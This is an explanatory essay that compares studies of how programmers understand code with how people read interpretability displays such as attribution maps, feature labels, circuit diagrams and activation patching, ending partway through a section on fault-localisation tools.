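# What empirical studies of how programmers understand code imply for human use of interpretability tools

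## The two activities compared: reading code and reading a neural network

Program comprehension is the process by which a person works out what code does and how. The research field of the same name dates from the late 1970s, when researchers began to watch programmers work on unfamiliar programs and to test what they had understood.

Since then, another group of people has taken up a job that looks similar. They study neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, and try to work out how a network turns an input into an output. Engineers design the training rather than writing that procedure themselves, and the training sets the network's parameters. In a large language model, these are billions of numbers that people can't make sense of just by looking at them. To learn anything from them, people need an interpretability tool, which is software that shows them something about the inside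 of a network or about what its output depends on.

People reading code and people reading a neural network both face something too large to take in whole. They form a hypothesis (a checkable guess about what some part does or why it fails), check it, and at some point decide that they have understood. For half a century, researchers have studied how programmers do this.

### How researchers study programmers

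*Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) defines its subject as both a person's deliberate attempt to work out what source code means and how far that attempt succeeds. The degree of success is hard to measure because nobody can observe understanding directly. A programmer who reads code builds a mental model of how the system works and uses it to predict what the system will do. Researchers can study that model only through what the programmer says and does, and how they answer questions.

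One way to study how programmers understand code is to have them talk while they work. In a study that Wyrich describes, Letovsky filmed six professional developers who thought aloud as they added a feature to an existing project. Researchers can then hear guesses as they form, including wrong ones that don't show in the finished work. But six people are too few to show how common a habit is.

Controlled experiments give up some of that detail for a firmer comparison. The experimenter varies one thing, such as the names used in a program, and measures how quickly and correctly people answer questions about the code. Some experiments compare tasks instead. Siegmund and colleagues scanned programmers' brains while they worked out what code did and while they looked for syntax errors, to separate the brain activity of understanding from the rest.

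In a field study, Xia and colleagues tracked 78 professionals at two Chinese companies across all the applications they used. These programmers spent about 58 percent of their time on comprehension, much of it in web browsers and documents. Maalej and colleagues observed and interviewed 28 professionals and surveyed 1,477 more. They found that programmers formed and tested hypotheses, as the theories of the 1980s had predicted. But the programmers ignored the comprehension tools that researchers had built for them and used compilers and text editors instead, which should concern anyone who builds displays.

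Wyrich points out that most experiments on code comprehension never define comprehension, so in practice it means whatever the task measured, and that the few studies comparing common measures mostly found that they do not correlate. This matters when applying the field's findings elsewhere, because a result about "understanding" is always a result about a particular test.

### One prompt in three displays

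An example shows what users of interpretability tools look at. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in at least two ways. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence during training and answered without identifying the state.

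An attribution map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, by their computed influence on the output. A common method measures how much the model's score for "Austin" would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly. The user would see the sentence with more influential words shaded more darkly. If "capital" and "Dallas" came out darkest, the map would fit both hypotheses equally well, since either route to the answer depends on those two words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) makes the general point that such methods indicate which inputs matter but not how the model processes them.

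To choose between the hypotheses, a user has to look inside the network. Many of its neurons, the smallest computing units, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern across many neurons that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set.

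For each feature, the user typically sees a list of text snippets on which it is strongly active and a feature label, a short description that a person or a language model has written after reading such snippets. If the snippets are all about Houston, Austin and the Alamo, the label might be "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, and found features for Texas active on the Dallas prompt. They call their labels "very rough interpretations". Even when a Texas feature is active, the model could be representing Texas without using it to arrive at "Austin".

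A circuit diagram addresses that gap. It is a graph of the features or components said to produce a behaviour, with the influences between them drawn as arrows. When software computes such a graph for one prompt, researchers call it an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method in detail. They build a stand-in for the model in which features replace part of the original machinery, run it on the prompt, and give every arrow a number:

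influence of feature *s* on feature *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight of the connection from *s* to *t*)

For a given prompt, the influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so within the stand-in the arrows are a complete explanation of why that feature was active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

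People do the rest by hand. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features and drew a small diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "say Austin". They also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the two hypotheses were compatible. This work is slow. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a researcher describes printing the activations for the same Dallas graph and annotating them by hand over several days.

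The small diagram is persuasive, but it may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. The graph describes the stand-in, which may reach the same output as the network by other means, and it covers only one prompt. The Dallas case is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

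### Testing the diagram by patching

Activation patching is a way to test such a claim on the original model. It replaces a piece of the network's internal activity with the same piece from another run, to see whether the output changes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the recipe carries over directly to Dallas:

1. Run the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answers "Sacramento". Save its internal activity.
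2. Run the Dallas prompt. The model answers "Austin".
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at one chosen layer and one chosen word, overwrite the activity with the saved numbers from the Oakland run.

If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the overwritten activity was enough, in this context, to account for the difference between the two prompts' answers. If it stays "Austin", the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat this over many layers, words and pairs of prompts.

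Where the activity is overwritten matters. Overwriting the activity for the city's name at the very bottom of the network amounts to typing "Oakland", so the answer would change whether the model reasons through the state or has memorised both sentences. Testing the two-step hypothesis requires a more targeted intervention. Lindsey and colleagues left "Dallas" in the prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". They exchanged selected features, whereas textbook patching copies a whole block of activity, but the logic is the same.

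### Where the comparison comes from

The idea that reading a network resembles reading a program comes from interpretability researchers themselves. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay, starts from reverse engineering, the craft of working out what a program does from its binary, the machine instructions that are left after compilation. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies a network's internal workings, is in his view the same craft on stranger material. He lists the parallels:

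| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations (internal activity) |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah's argument depends mostly on the bottom row. Someone can't understand a statement such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what *x* and *y* stand for. Ordinary programmers have variable names to help them, but reverse engineers generally do not, so they must first decide how to divide the memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. Olah thinks that people who study networks are in almost exactly this position, and he concludes that finding understandable features is arguably the central task. He also expects the work to be at least as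 hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

The table matches the things people read but doesn't compare how people read them. People can make quite different mistakes when reading two objects with the same structure. The sources are also about different kinds of code. Olah compares networks to binaries, whereas the comprehension research that Wyrich reviews is mostly about source code, which still has its names and comments.

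Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, came closer to comparing people who read code with people who read neural networks. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains his notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer. Yona runs a program on many inputs to get a feel for its behaviour, guesses what might be happening inside, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between his guesses. He does not try to translate the whole program back into source code, which he regards as a massive waste of time.

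Much of a reverse engineer's skill lies in finding the right place to look. For example, he may want to know how a program checks its serial number. A wrong number brings up an error window, so he sets a breakpoint, a marker that halts the program, at every instruction that opens a window. He then enters a wrong number, sees which breakpoint halts the program, and traces back to the code that led to that instruction. At other times he can recognize what code does from a pattern in it. Multiplication of decimal numbers is rare in most code, so a large block of it, called from the part that handles images, is very probably decompressing a picture. Researchers on program comprehension would call such a pattern a beacon, a familiar sign that a reader takes as evidence for a hypothesis.

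Yona also told Nanda that beginners use bottom-up comprehension, following every detail of what moves where and hoping that a purpose will emerge. Experts, he said, use top-down comprehension. They start with a guess about the purpose, look for signs of it, and examine the details only once they have found something worth the effort. He said a common mistake is never switching to the top-down approach.

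All this comes from one practitioner's account of his trade, with no measurements. Nanda found the mindset "pretty analogous" to his own, but wrote that he had no idea whether the contrast between beginners and experts carried over. The notes also record one large difference. Software mostly represents its inputs in standard ways that an expert already knows, while finding the representations in a network is very hard.

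### Where the person comes in

A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describes the usual research cycle as decomposition, description and validation. Researchers split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and check those hypotheses against the model's behaviour, for example with activation patching.

Software can do most of the decomposition once someone has chosen a method, but description and validation need a person to come up with a hypothesis and a test that could refute it. In the Dallas study, description meant reading snippets, writing the label "Texas" and drawing the diagram's arrows. For validation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, as expected from the diagram. They had fixed their labels and groupings before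 measuring the effects, a precaution against the risk that researchers might adjust their explanation to fit the results. In a 2025 review of the method by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that still need validation.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that reads the latest experimental results, lists three to five plausible hypotheses, proposes the next experiments, and repeats this until it settles on a final description. Similarly, Ruven Brooks described understanding a program as the "successive refinement of hypotheses" about its operation, in the 1978 essay with which Wyrich begins his history of the field.

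So the comparison is strongest for description and validation. The practical question is which findings about programmers should change how people design, read and evaluate attribution maps, feature labels and circuit diagrams. If programmers reliably misread a certain kind of diagram, or stop testing too early under certain conditions, designers of interpretability tools have a reason to check whether their own users make the same mistake. Only studies of people who read networks can show whether they do.

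### How little direct evidence there is

Such measurements are scarce for the newer displays. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from outside mechanistic interpretability, mainly from attribution maps and other methods that score the importance of inputs. In their own experiment, they gave 61 people without a background in the field either PatchLens, a browser tool for patching, or an existing interactive explainer. The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive.

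Other studies of people using features are recent and mostly small:

- *ConceptViz* (2025) tested a tool for exploring features on 12 computer science students, to see whether its components helped them and whether the whole was usable.
- *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students without specialist knowledge rate whether features of an image model were interpretable, with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" as the options.
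- *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave each participant a two-hour video session with a feature browser called SAEfarer, and deliberately left them free to explore as they liked.
- *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 participants, who named what two units of a sparse autoencoder responded to and then scored images as they expected each unit to. Two units alone took them 25 minutes on average.

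These studies measure different things. A person can enjoy a tool, or find a feature interpretable, and still be wrong about what the network does. Scoring images is a stricter test of understanding what a unit responds to, because the experimenter can compare the scores with the unit's actual activity. It doesn't show what the network uses the unit for. Barez and colleagues similarly complain that researchers across the field often validate their explanations by how plausible they seem.

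The known-answer task would help most. In this kind of task, the experimenters planted the mechanism or already know it, so they can mark a user's conclusion right or wrong. This takes little extra effort in studies of programmers, because the experimenters can write the program themselves. With a neural network, somebody first has to build one and be sure how it works.

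## How a first hypothesis is formed

Researchers disagreed throughout the 1980s about whether programmers understand unfamiliar code top-down, from a guess about its purpose, or bottom-up, from its details. The answer affects how interpretability tools should be designed, because a display that helps people check a hypothesis is of little use to people who don't have one yet.

### Starting from a guess about purpose

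Ruven Brooks thought that the guess comes first, and in 1983 he published a full theory of how. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, goes through it step by step. In Brooks's view, a programmer translates a problem in the world, such as billing customers, through several intermediate descriptions into code. A reader has to rebuild that translation:

1. The reader forms a primary hypothesis about what the whole program does, as soon as they know anything at all about its purpose. The program's name is usually enough. A typical primary hypothesis is "This program produces invoices."
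2. From what they know about invoicing and about programming, the reader derives narrower hypotheses, and follows one line of them down before starting on the next.
3. Once a hypothesis is specific enough for visible details to support it, the reader scans the code for beacons. For the hypothesis "this part sorts something", a beacon could be a pair of loops with code inside that compares two values and swaps them.
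4. If the reader is satisfied, they tie those lines to the hypothesis, treat them as explained, and return to a hypothesis they have not yet checked.
5. If some hypotheses or some lines are left over, the reader either changes a hypothesis or reassigns the lines.

Readers can also form hypotheses from the code. A reader who comes across unmistakable sorting code while looking for something else is likely to later form a hypothesis about sorting. But in this theory, hypotheses come mostly from the reader's knowledge, and the reader uses the code mostly to confirm or refute them.

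There was little direct evidence for all this. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, von Mayrhauser and Vans's 1995 comparison of six theories, lists only self-observation as Brooks's experimental support. Susan Wiedenbeck tested beacons independently by having programmers study a program briefly and then recall it, on the assumption that people remember the lines that matter to their understanding. Tiemens reports that experts recalled 77 percent of the beacon lines and 47 percent of the others. Novices recalled 13 percent and 30 percent, partly because they remembered the program from the top down and many beacons were deep inside it. So experts notice beacons and novices seem not to, but remembering a line doesn't show that a programmer used it to check a guess.

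In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers have a stock of plans, which are generic program fragments for common tasks. The plan for counting, for example, sets a counter to zero and adds one each time something happens. Experts also know what Soloway and Ehrlich call rules of discourse, the conventions that programmers expect one another to follow, such as that a variable's name should relate to its purpose.

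Soloway and his colleagues tested this by removing a line from a program and asking programmers to fill the gap. Programmers tended to write the line that the plan required. They had more trouble understanding programs that broke up a plan. When the clues pointed to two plans, only experts, not novices, could resolve the conflict. Von Mayrhauser and Vans conclude that unconventional code is much harder to understand, even for experts.

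An expert's first guess about a program is good partly because the program's author learned the same conventions. Users of interpretability tools can't count on shared conventions, because nothing in a network's training requires the result to resemble anything a person has seen before. Some patterns recur across networks, and researchers can learn them, but someone has to discover them first.

### Starting from the code

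Nancy Pennington tested the plan theory against a rival, which holds that experts first group lines by control flow, the order in which the computer executes them. In this theory, experts pick out sequences, loops and branches, and only later work out what these are for.

In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) tested 80 professional programmers with at least three years' experience. Half worked in COBOL and half in FORTRAN. Each studied eight 15-line segments taken from programs in use at Chicago companies, with four and a half minutes for each segment. One segment calculated the average size of customers' orders.

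The two theories group lines differently. In the order program, one line sets a total to zero before the loop, and another line inside the loop adds each order to it. These two lines belong to the same plan but are in different blocks. The line that reads the first customer record is in the same block as the line that sets the total to zero but belongs to a different plan. People recognise an item faster if they have just seen one that is close to it in memory, so Pennington showed her participants single lines and asked whether each came from the segment. They recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster on average after a line from the same block than after a line from the same plan. Among the quarter who understood the segments best, the difference was 237 milliseconds.

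Their answers to questions about the segments pointed the same way:

| Question about | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 15% |
| Control flow | 21% |
| Data flow (which values affect which others) | 28% |
| The program's state at a given moment | 30% |
| Function (what the program is meant to achieve) | 34% |

This first study was an unfavourable test of Brooks's theory, because fifteen lines without context give a reader little to base a guess on. For her second study, Pennington invited back 40 of the same programmers and gave them a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in building designs. Comments at the top described what it did. After 45 minutes, the programmers still answered questions about control flow best and did worse on function. When they summarised the program, 57 percent of their statements were about procedure and only 13 percent about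 function.

The programmers in Pennington's study then had 30 minutes to modify the program, after which the order reversed, with the fewest errors on data flow and function and more on control flow. The shift was larger among those who had to think aloud, so Pennington suspected that the modification task caused it, not just the extra time.

These results count against the idea that experts recognise a program's purpose at a glance from their stock of plans. They don't show that experts read without guessing, because Pennington measured what people could remember and answer without the listing, while Brooks's theory is about the guesses they make as they read. In the second study, the opening comments gave the program's general purpose, so participants could hold a correct primary hypothesis and still not know which parts of the code served that purpose.

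Pennington's programmers could also divide up the text before understanding it, because programming languages mark the beginning of a loop or a branch with a keyword. A network's parameters have no such marks, so Lindsey and colleagues had to group the Dallas features by hand, according to their meaning. Starting from the details is therefore likely to be slower and involve more guessing with a network than with a program. This is an inference from how code and networks differ, and no experiment has compared the two.

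### Moving between the two

Stanley Letovsky's recordings of professional programmers thinking aloud suggest that people work both from a program's goals to its code and from its code to its goals. In *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), he describes readers who keep asking questions and offering conjectures (hypotheses). Von Mayrhauser and Vans list his three main types. A "why" conjecture is about the purpose of a function or design choice, a "how" conjecture is about how the program reaches some goal, and a "what" conjecture is about what kind of thing a variable or function is. Readers' confidence in their conjectures ranges from near certainty to almost none. Letovsky's theory also allows for readers who know that the program must achieve some goal but haven't yet found the code that does it. In his account, readers work in whichever direction they think will teach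 them most.

Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn against understanding based on "purely local clues". A delocalised plan is a single plan whose code is in several places. A reader who has seen only one of those places may form a first hypothesis about its purpose that fits that code perfectly but is wrong for the program. Someone who looks at one feature in a network could easily make the same mistake when the model's behaviour depends on that feature together with others elsewhere.

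Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined the theories into one. In their version, a programmer reading unfamiliar code block by block might notice a beacon for sorting, hypothesise that the code sorts something, and look for further signs of it. If the programmer then meets code they don't recognise, they go back to reading block by block. Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed this switching in programmers working on large systems.

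A theory that lets readers switch at any moment between starting from a guess and working up from the details is hard to refute. Its most useful claim is that people start from a guess when the material is familiar and go back to the details when it isn't. Even this claim rests on narrow evidence. By von Mayrhauser and Vans's count, only one experiment had used a program of more than 40,000 lines, two had used programs of between 900 and 40,000 lines, and the rest had used smaller ones. More studies have followed, but *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, 2022), a review of 187 publications from 1977 to 2020, still describes scattered research and no agreement on what it means to understand a program.

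### What experts leave unread

Programmers at work usually want to change something in a program, but most of these theories assume that they want to understand all of it. In the 1980s, Littman and colleagues found that programmers approached changes in two equally common ways. Systematic readers traced in detail how data and control passed between the parts of the program before they changed anything. As-needed readers tried to find the part that needed changing and studied only that.

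In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson found that all 12 participants read code only as needed. The researchers gave these experienced programmers an uncommented 636-line text formatter written in Pascal and asked each of them to make one of four changes, such as centring the headers and footers automatically. Participants had to request each piece of code or documentation separately and say why they wanted it, so the experiment recorded what they expected to find before they saw it.

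On average, the participants looked at a fifth of the program's procedures and less than a third of its lines. They never saw the names of about a quarter of the procedures. They built their understanding up from the details only when they thought the code was directly relevant, when they had no hypothesis, or when their hypothesis had failed. In all the sessions, Koenemann and Robertson found just two cases of a participant intensively working through what the computer would do.

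Instead of reading, participants guessed, and many of their guesses were very good. Those who had seen `putfoot`, a procedure that prints the footer, correctly predicted that there would be a `puthead`. "You like to believe other programmers are rational," one of them explained. Others guessed that the procedure `page` would lead them to the headers, because a user of the formatter would expect a page command to start a new page. These guesses illustrate Brooks's theory, because participants based their hypotheses on what they knew about documents and other programmers.

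Koenemann and Robertson think that Littman's group saw systematic readers because its program was much smaller. Reading everything soon takes too much time as programs grow. Koenemann and Robertson's own experiment probably exaggerated selective reading, since having to request each piece separately made browsing tedious, although the participants said they had worked in their normal way. Reading selectively also led participants to miss some interactions between distant parts of the program, most of which they would have noticed at once if they had been able to run their changes.

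If size forces people to read as needed, users of interpretability tools must read that way too. Nobody could read all 30 million features behind the Dallas example, or even every arrow in a typical pruned graph. People look where they expect to find something, so their expectations determine what they see.

A 2006 study of programmers shows how much can depend on those early choices. Ko, Myers and colleagues look back on it in *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code* (2025). In the original study, they gave developers a Java painting program of about 500 lines, with three faults to fix and two features to add, and recorded their screens. The developers searched, scrolled and followed references until they had gathered code that might be relevant.

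Developers given the same problem differed in what they found relevant, in what order, and in how much they reread. Most of these differences came from early choices about what to attend to, and the differences largely explained who was productive and successful. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that productivity depends on the code and the tools as well as on the person. But the early choices were not randomly assigned, so better developers may also choose better places to start. The retrospective mentions another study from that time, by Robillard and colleagues, in which methodical investigation worked better than opportunistic investigation, so reading as needed may not be the best approach even if it is unavoidable.

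Ko and colleagues cite a study by Xia and colleagues, which recorded professional developers and found that they spent about 24 percent of their time navigating code. A poor first hypothesis can lead developers to spend much of that time looking in the wrong places.

### How often the first hypothesis is right

*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) cites the 2006 study as evidence that developers often start from wrong hypotheses and waste time on irrelevant code. Alaboudi and LaToza wanted to know how often this happens and what would help.

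The researchers began by watching recordings of three programmers who had broadcast their work live. One of them couldn't get a face-detection program to compile. He spent around 20 minutes on suggestions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, checking for typos and changing compilers. The answer was already online, but he didn't know what to search for until two viewers offered the hypothesis that the fault lay in how the program was linked to OpenCV, the image library it used. He then searched for "link to openCv" and fixed the problem.

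For the main experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza recruited 20 people from a graduate course in software engineering. Their experience in industry ranged from none to 20 years, with a median of two. Each of them worked on three small web programs of 36 to 45 lines. Each program contained one fault taken from a real question on Stack Overflow, and each fault involved the misuse of a library or of the browser's built-in functions. Participants couldn't use the internet. They had to write down their hypotheses in three stages, with more information at each. The counts below come from the 20 sessions in which they had no further help:

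| Stage | What participants had | Time limit | Hypotheses so far | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fault report and the running program, without its code | 7 minutes | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| 2 | The code and documentation, but no way to run the program | 10 minutes | 35 | 9 (26%) |
| 3 | The code, with the ability to edit and run it | 20 minutes | 38 | 15 (39%) |

The median participant reported two hypotheses per fault by the end, although participants were encouraged to write down as many as they could. People seem to think of one or two explanations rather than choose among a wide range.

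The 11 percent at stage one is the success rate of guesses from symptoms alone, because participants hadn't yet seen any code. Alaboudi and LaToza counted a hypothesis as correct only if it named a concrete cause that someone could check, so "the defect is caused by a third party library" was too vague. The low percentages are shares of hypotheses, not of people. Among the unaided participants, 45 percent had a correct hypothesis by stage two, before they could edit the code, and 75 percent had one by stage three.

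Across all 60 sessions, participants who had a correct hypothesis by stage two were about five times more likely to fix the fault. Ability could partly explain this, even though the analysis controlled for experience and scores on a short test of technical knowledge. But in six of the 20 unsuccessful sessions, the participant had identified the cause by stage two and still couldn't repair the fault.

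The better evidence that hypotheses matter comes from sessions in which participants received help. Each participant did one task without help, one with two possible fault locations, and one with two possible hypotheses. Each pair listed a wrong option first and the right one second. Participants fixed the fault in 11 of 20 sessions without help, 13 of 20 with locations, and 16 of 20 with hypotheses.

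Alaboudi and LaToza report that offered hypotheses made success six times more likely. The figure is an odds ratio of 6.24, which is easy to misread. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

without help: 11 / 9 ≈ 1.2

with offered hypotheses: 16 / 4 = 4

With offered hypotheses, the success rate rose from 55 to 80 percent, so the odds of success were a little over three times as high. Adjusting for the task and for participants' experience and knowledge raises that ratio to 6.24. The standard error that Alaboudi and LaToza report implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 35 for the adjusted ratio, and the 60 sessions were not independent because they came from only 20 people. The experiment gives good reason to think that offered hypotheses help, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

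The hypotheses also came with advice on how to test them, so participants received knowledge along with the guesses. For one fault, the advice explained that a certain function returns a collection "that you have to iterate over", which is very nearly the repair. A tool that offered only a guess, or whose two guesses were both wrong, might help much less.

The locations had no significant effect on success or on the share of participants who formed a correct hypothesis. By stage three, 60 percent of those with locations had formed a correct hypothesis, compared with 75 percent of those without help. One participant said the marked line let her concentrate on that part of the code, but she was "still not sure how to fix the code". In a 40-line program, though, locating the problem is the easy part, and Alaboudi and LaToza accept that locations might help more in larger programs.

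### First hypotheses about a language model

The closest evidence to these observations from users of interpretability tools comes from a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before they designed PatchLens. The participants were thirteen graduate students in philosophy with no background in machine-learning research. They used a technique called the logit lens. A language model passes its input through many layers, and normally only the final layer's activity is converted into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers and shows the results in a grid, where each cell contains the highest-scoring word for one layer and one position in the prompt.

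The students worked through a tutorial with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something potentially interesting. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and used the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer produced "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". Another student tested whether the model prepares a rhyme in advance, and saw near-rhyming word fragments in the intermediate layers before the rhyme itself appeared.

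Both students had a hypothesis before they used the display. They already knew about stereotypes and verse, and they searched the display for signs of them, much as Koenemann and Robertson's programmers searched for `puthead`. The workshop can't show that people usually work this way, because it asked everyone for a question of their own. It also can't show whether the students' hypotheses were right. Nobody knew the true mechanism, so nobody could check the hypotheses against it, as Alaboudi and LaToza could with their participants' hypotheses. "Steward" in a middle layer is consistent with the model having considered a stereotype, but the logit lens shows only what information is present, and the model may not use it.

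The students had trouble once they wanted to go beyond one prompt. The student with the stereotype question was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", and another produced more variations of a prompt than they could read. Prompts were also unexpectedly hard to write, because the logit lens works best when the text has a single predictable next word. The rhyming student's first attempt failed because the model predicted a more common word that didn't rhyme. Several students asked, on their own initiative, for a way to intervene on the model to test whether it used what they had seen.

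In their discussion of design, Lincroft and colleagues point to the difficulty of interpreting a patch that leaves the output unchanged. A researcher learns something from this result about where the information isn't, but to a beginner it could mean that the hypothesis is wrong, the prompt is bad or the tool is broken. Programmers have a milder form of this difficulty, because when they don't find the loop they expected, they can at least read the code that is there instead.

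The students' prior knowledge was also partly about the wrong thing, because most of them knew language models as chat assistants. It confused them that the model predicts a next word at every position in the prompt, not only at the end, and discussion of this took up much of the session. The students who had been most confident that they could explain how such models produce text became less confident. Lincroft and colleagues see this as a healthy correction. It also shows that a user can have many ideas about what a model might be doing but lack the knowledge to turn them into good hypotheses about its mechanism.

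The study involved a small group from a single discipline working in a programming notebook, and Lincroft and colleagues treat the results only as a guide to design. The guided activities in PatchLens supply both a hypothesis and an interpretation before the user runs a first experiment. This is close to what helped in Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, but the faults there came from Stack Overflow, where someone had already found the right explanation, whereas nobody can explain most of what a language model does.

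Studies of programmers suggest that a user's first hypothesis about a network will strongly affect what they find later, because they can look at so little of the network. That hypothesis is also likely to come more from what they already know than from the display. In the Dallas example, before looking at a single feature, someone could propose both that the model reasons through Texas and that it has memorised the answer, since a person might know the capital in either way. An experienced programmer's guesses draw on thousands of programs written by people, but guesses about a network tend to draw on how people would do the task, which is a poorer guide to what training has produced.

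The 11 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often such guesses are wrong with interpretability tools, because it comes from three faults in tiny web programs, described by people who hadn't yet seen the code. Alaboudi and LaToza's procedure would still be usable. Users could write down a hypothesis after seeing only the model's outputs, again after seeing the display, and a third time after intervening on the model. If the task had a known answer, the experimenters could then count how many hypotheses were right at each stage and see whether the display had improved them.

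## Being shown where to look: fault localisation and attribution maps

If people can read only a small part of a program or network, software that points them to the right part should help a great deal. Fault localisation tools rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain the fault. Attribution maps score the parts of a model's input by their estimated influence on its output. With either tool, the person still has to work out why the marked place matters. Researchers have tested both kinds of tool on people, so this is one of the few areas with evidence about both programmers and users of interpretability tools.

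### How each tool computes its highlights

Tarantula, a widely studied method of fault localisation, needs only a program's tests and a record of which lines each test runs. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, give every line a score:

suspiciousness = (share of failing tests that run the line) / (share of failing tests that run it + share of passing tests that run it)

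Suppose that two of a program's ten tests fail. A line that runs in both failing tests and in two of the eight passing tests scores

(2/2) / (2/2 + 2/8) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

A line that every test runs scores 0.5, and a line that only passing tests run scores 0. The programmer is supposed to read the lines in descending order of score. An earlier version of the tool instead coloured the lines like a heat map, from red for the most suspicious through yellow to green.

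Jones and Harrold illustrate the score with a 13-line program that should print the middle one of three numbers. Line 7 reads `m = y` but should read `m = x`. Of the six tests, only the one with the numbers 2, 1 and 3 fails. It runs line 7, and so does a passing test with the numbers 3, 3 and 5, where *x* and *y* are equal and the mistake makes no difference. Line 7 therefore scores 1 / (1 + 1/5), or about 0.83, the highest in the program. Line 6 is correct but has the second-highest score, 0.71, because the program has to run it to reach line 7. Line 5 is also `m = y`, but it is correct there and scores 0. The score depends only on which tests run a line, so the programmer still has to find out what is wrong with the line.

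A common way to compute an attribution map is gradient-times-input. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method multiplies it by the input's current value:

attribution of an input = (its value) × (rate at which the output changes with it)

Two tiny models show what this leaves out. Each has two inputs, *x1* = 2 and *x2* = 3:

| Model | Output | Rates of change | Attribution of *x1* | Attribution of *x2* |
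|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x1* · *x2* | 6 | 3 and 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 3·*x1* + 2·*x2* | 12 | 3 and 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The maps are identical, but the models work differently. If *x1* falls to zero, *x2* stops mattering in the first model but still contributes 6 in the second. A user who saw only these maps could not tell whether the inputs act together or separately. A second map at *x1* = 4 and *x2* = 3 would distinguish the models, because the attributions would be 12 and 12 in the first and 12 and 6 in the second. But the user would have to suspect that the first map could fit more than one model, and then choose an input that separates them.

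### Programmers with a ranked list

Researchers usually judge a fault localisation method by how high it ranks the faulty line. This measures usefulness well only if programmers read the list from the top and recognise the fault when they reach it. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested these assumptions on graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry.

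The students had 30 minutes for each of two faults. In a 2,403-line version of the game Tetris, square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. In NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files, a file with matching tags produced an error message about mismatched tags. Each of the 24 students in the main experiment worked on one fault with ordinary debugging tools and the other with those tools plus a list of lines ranked by Tarantula score. They could click an entry to go to that line.

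| Average completion time (minutes:seconds) | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all students | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, high performers | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference among the high performers, the ten students who finished both tasks, is statistically significant. Parnin and Orso singled them out after noticing that some students had gained much more than others. A result from ten students chosen this way is weak evidence, although an earlier trial had also found a significant gain on Tetris.

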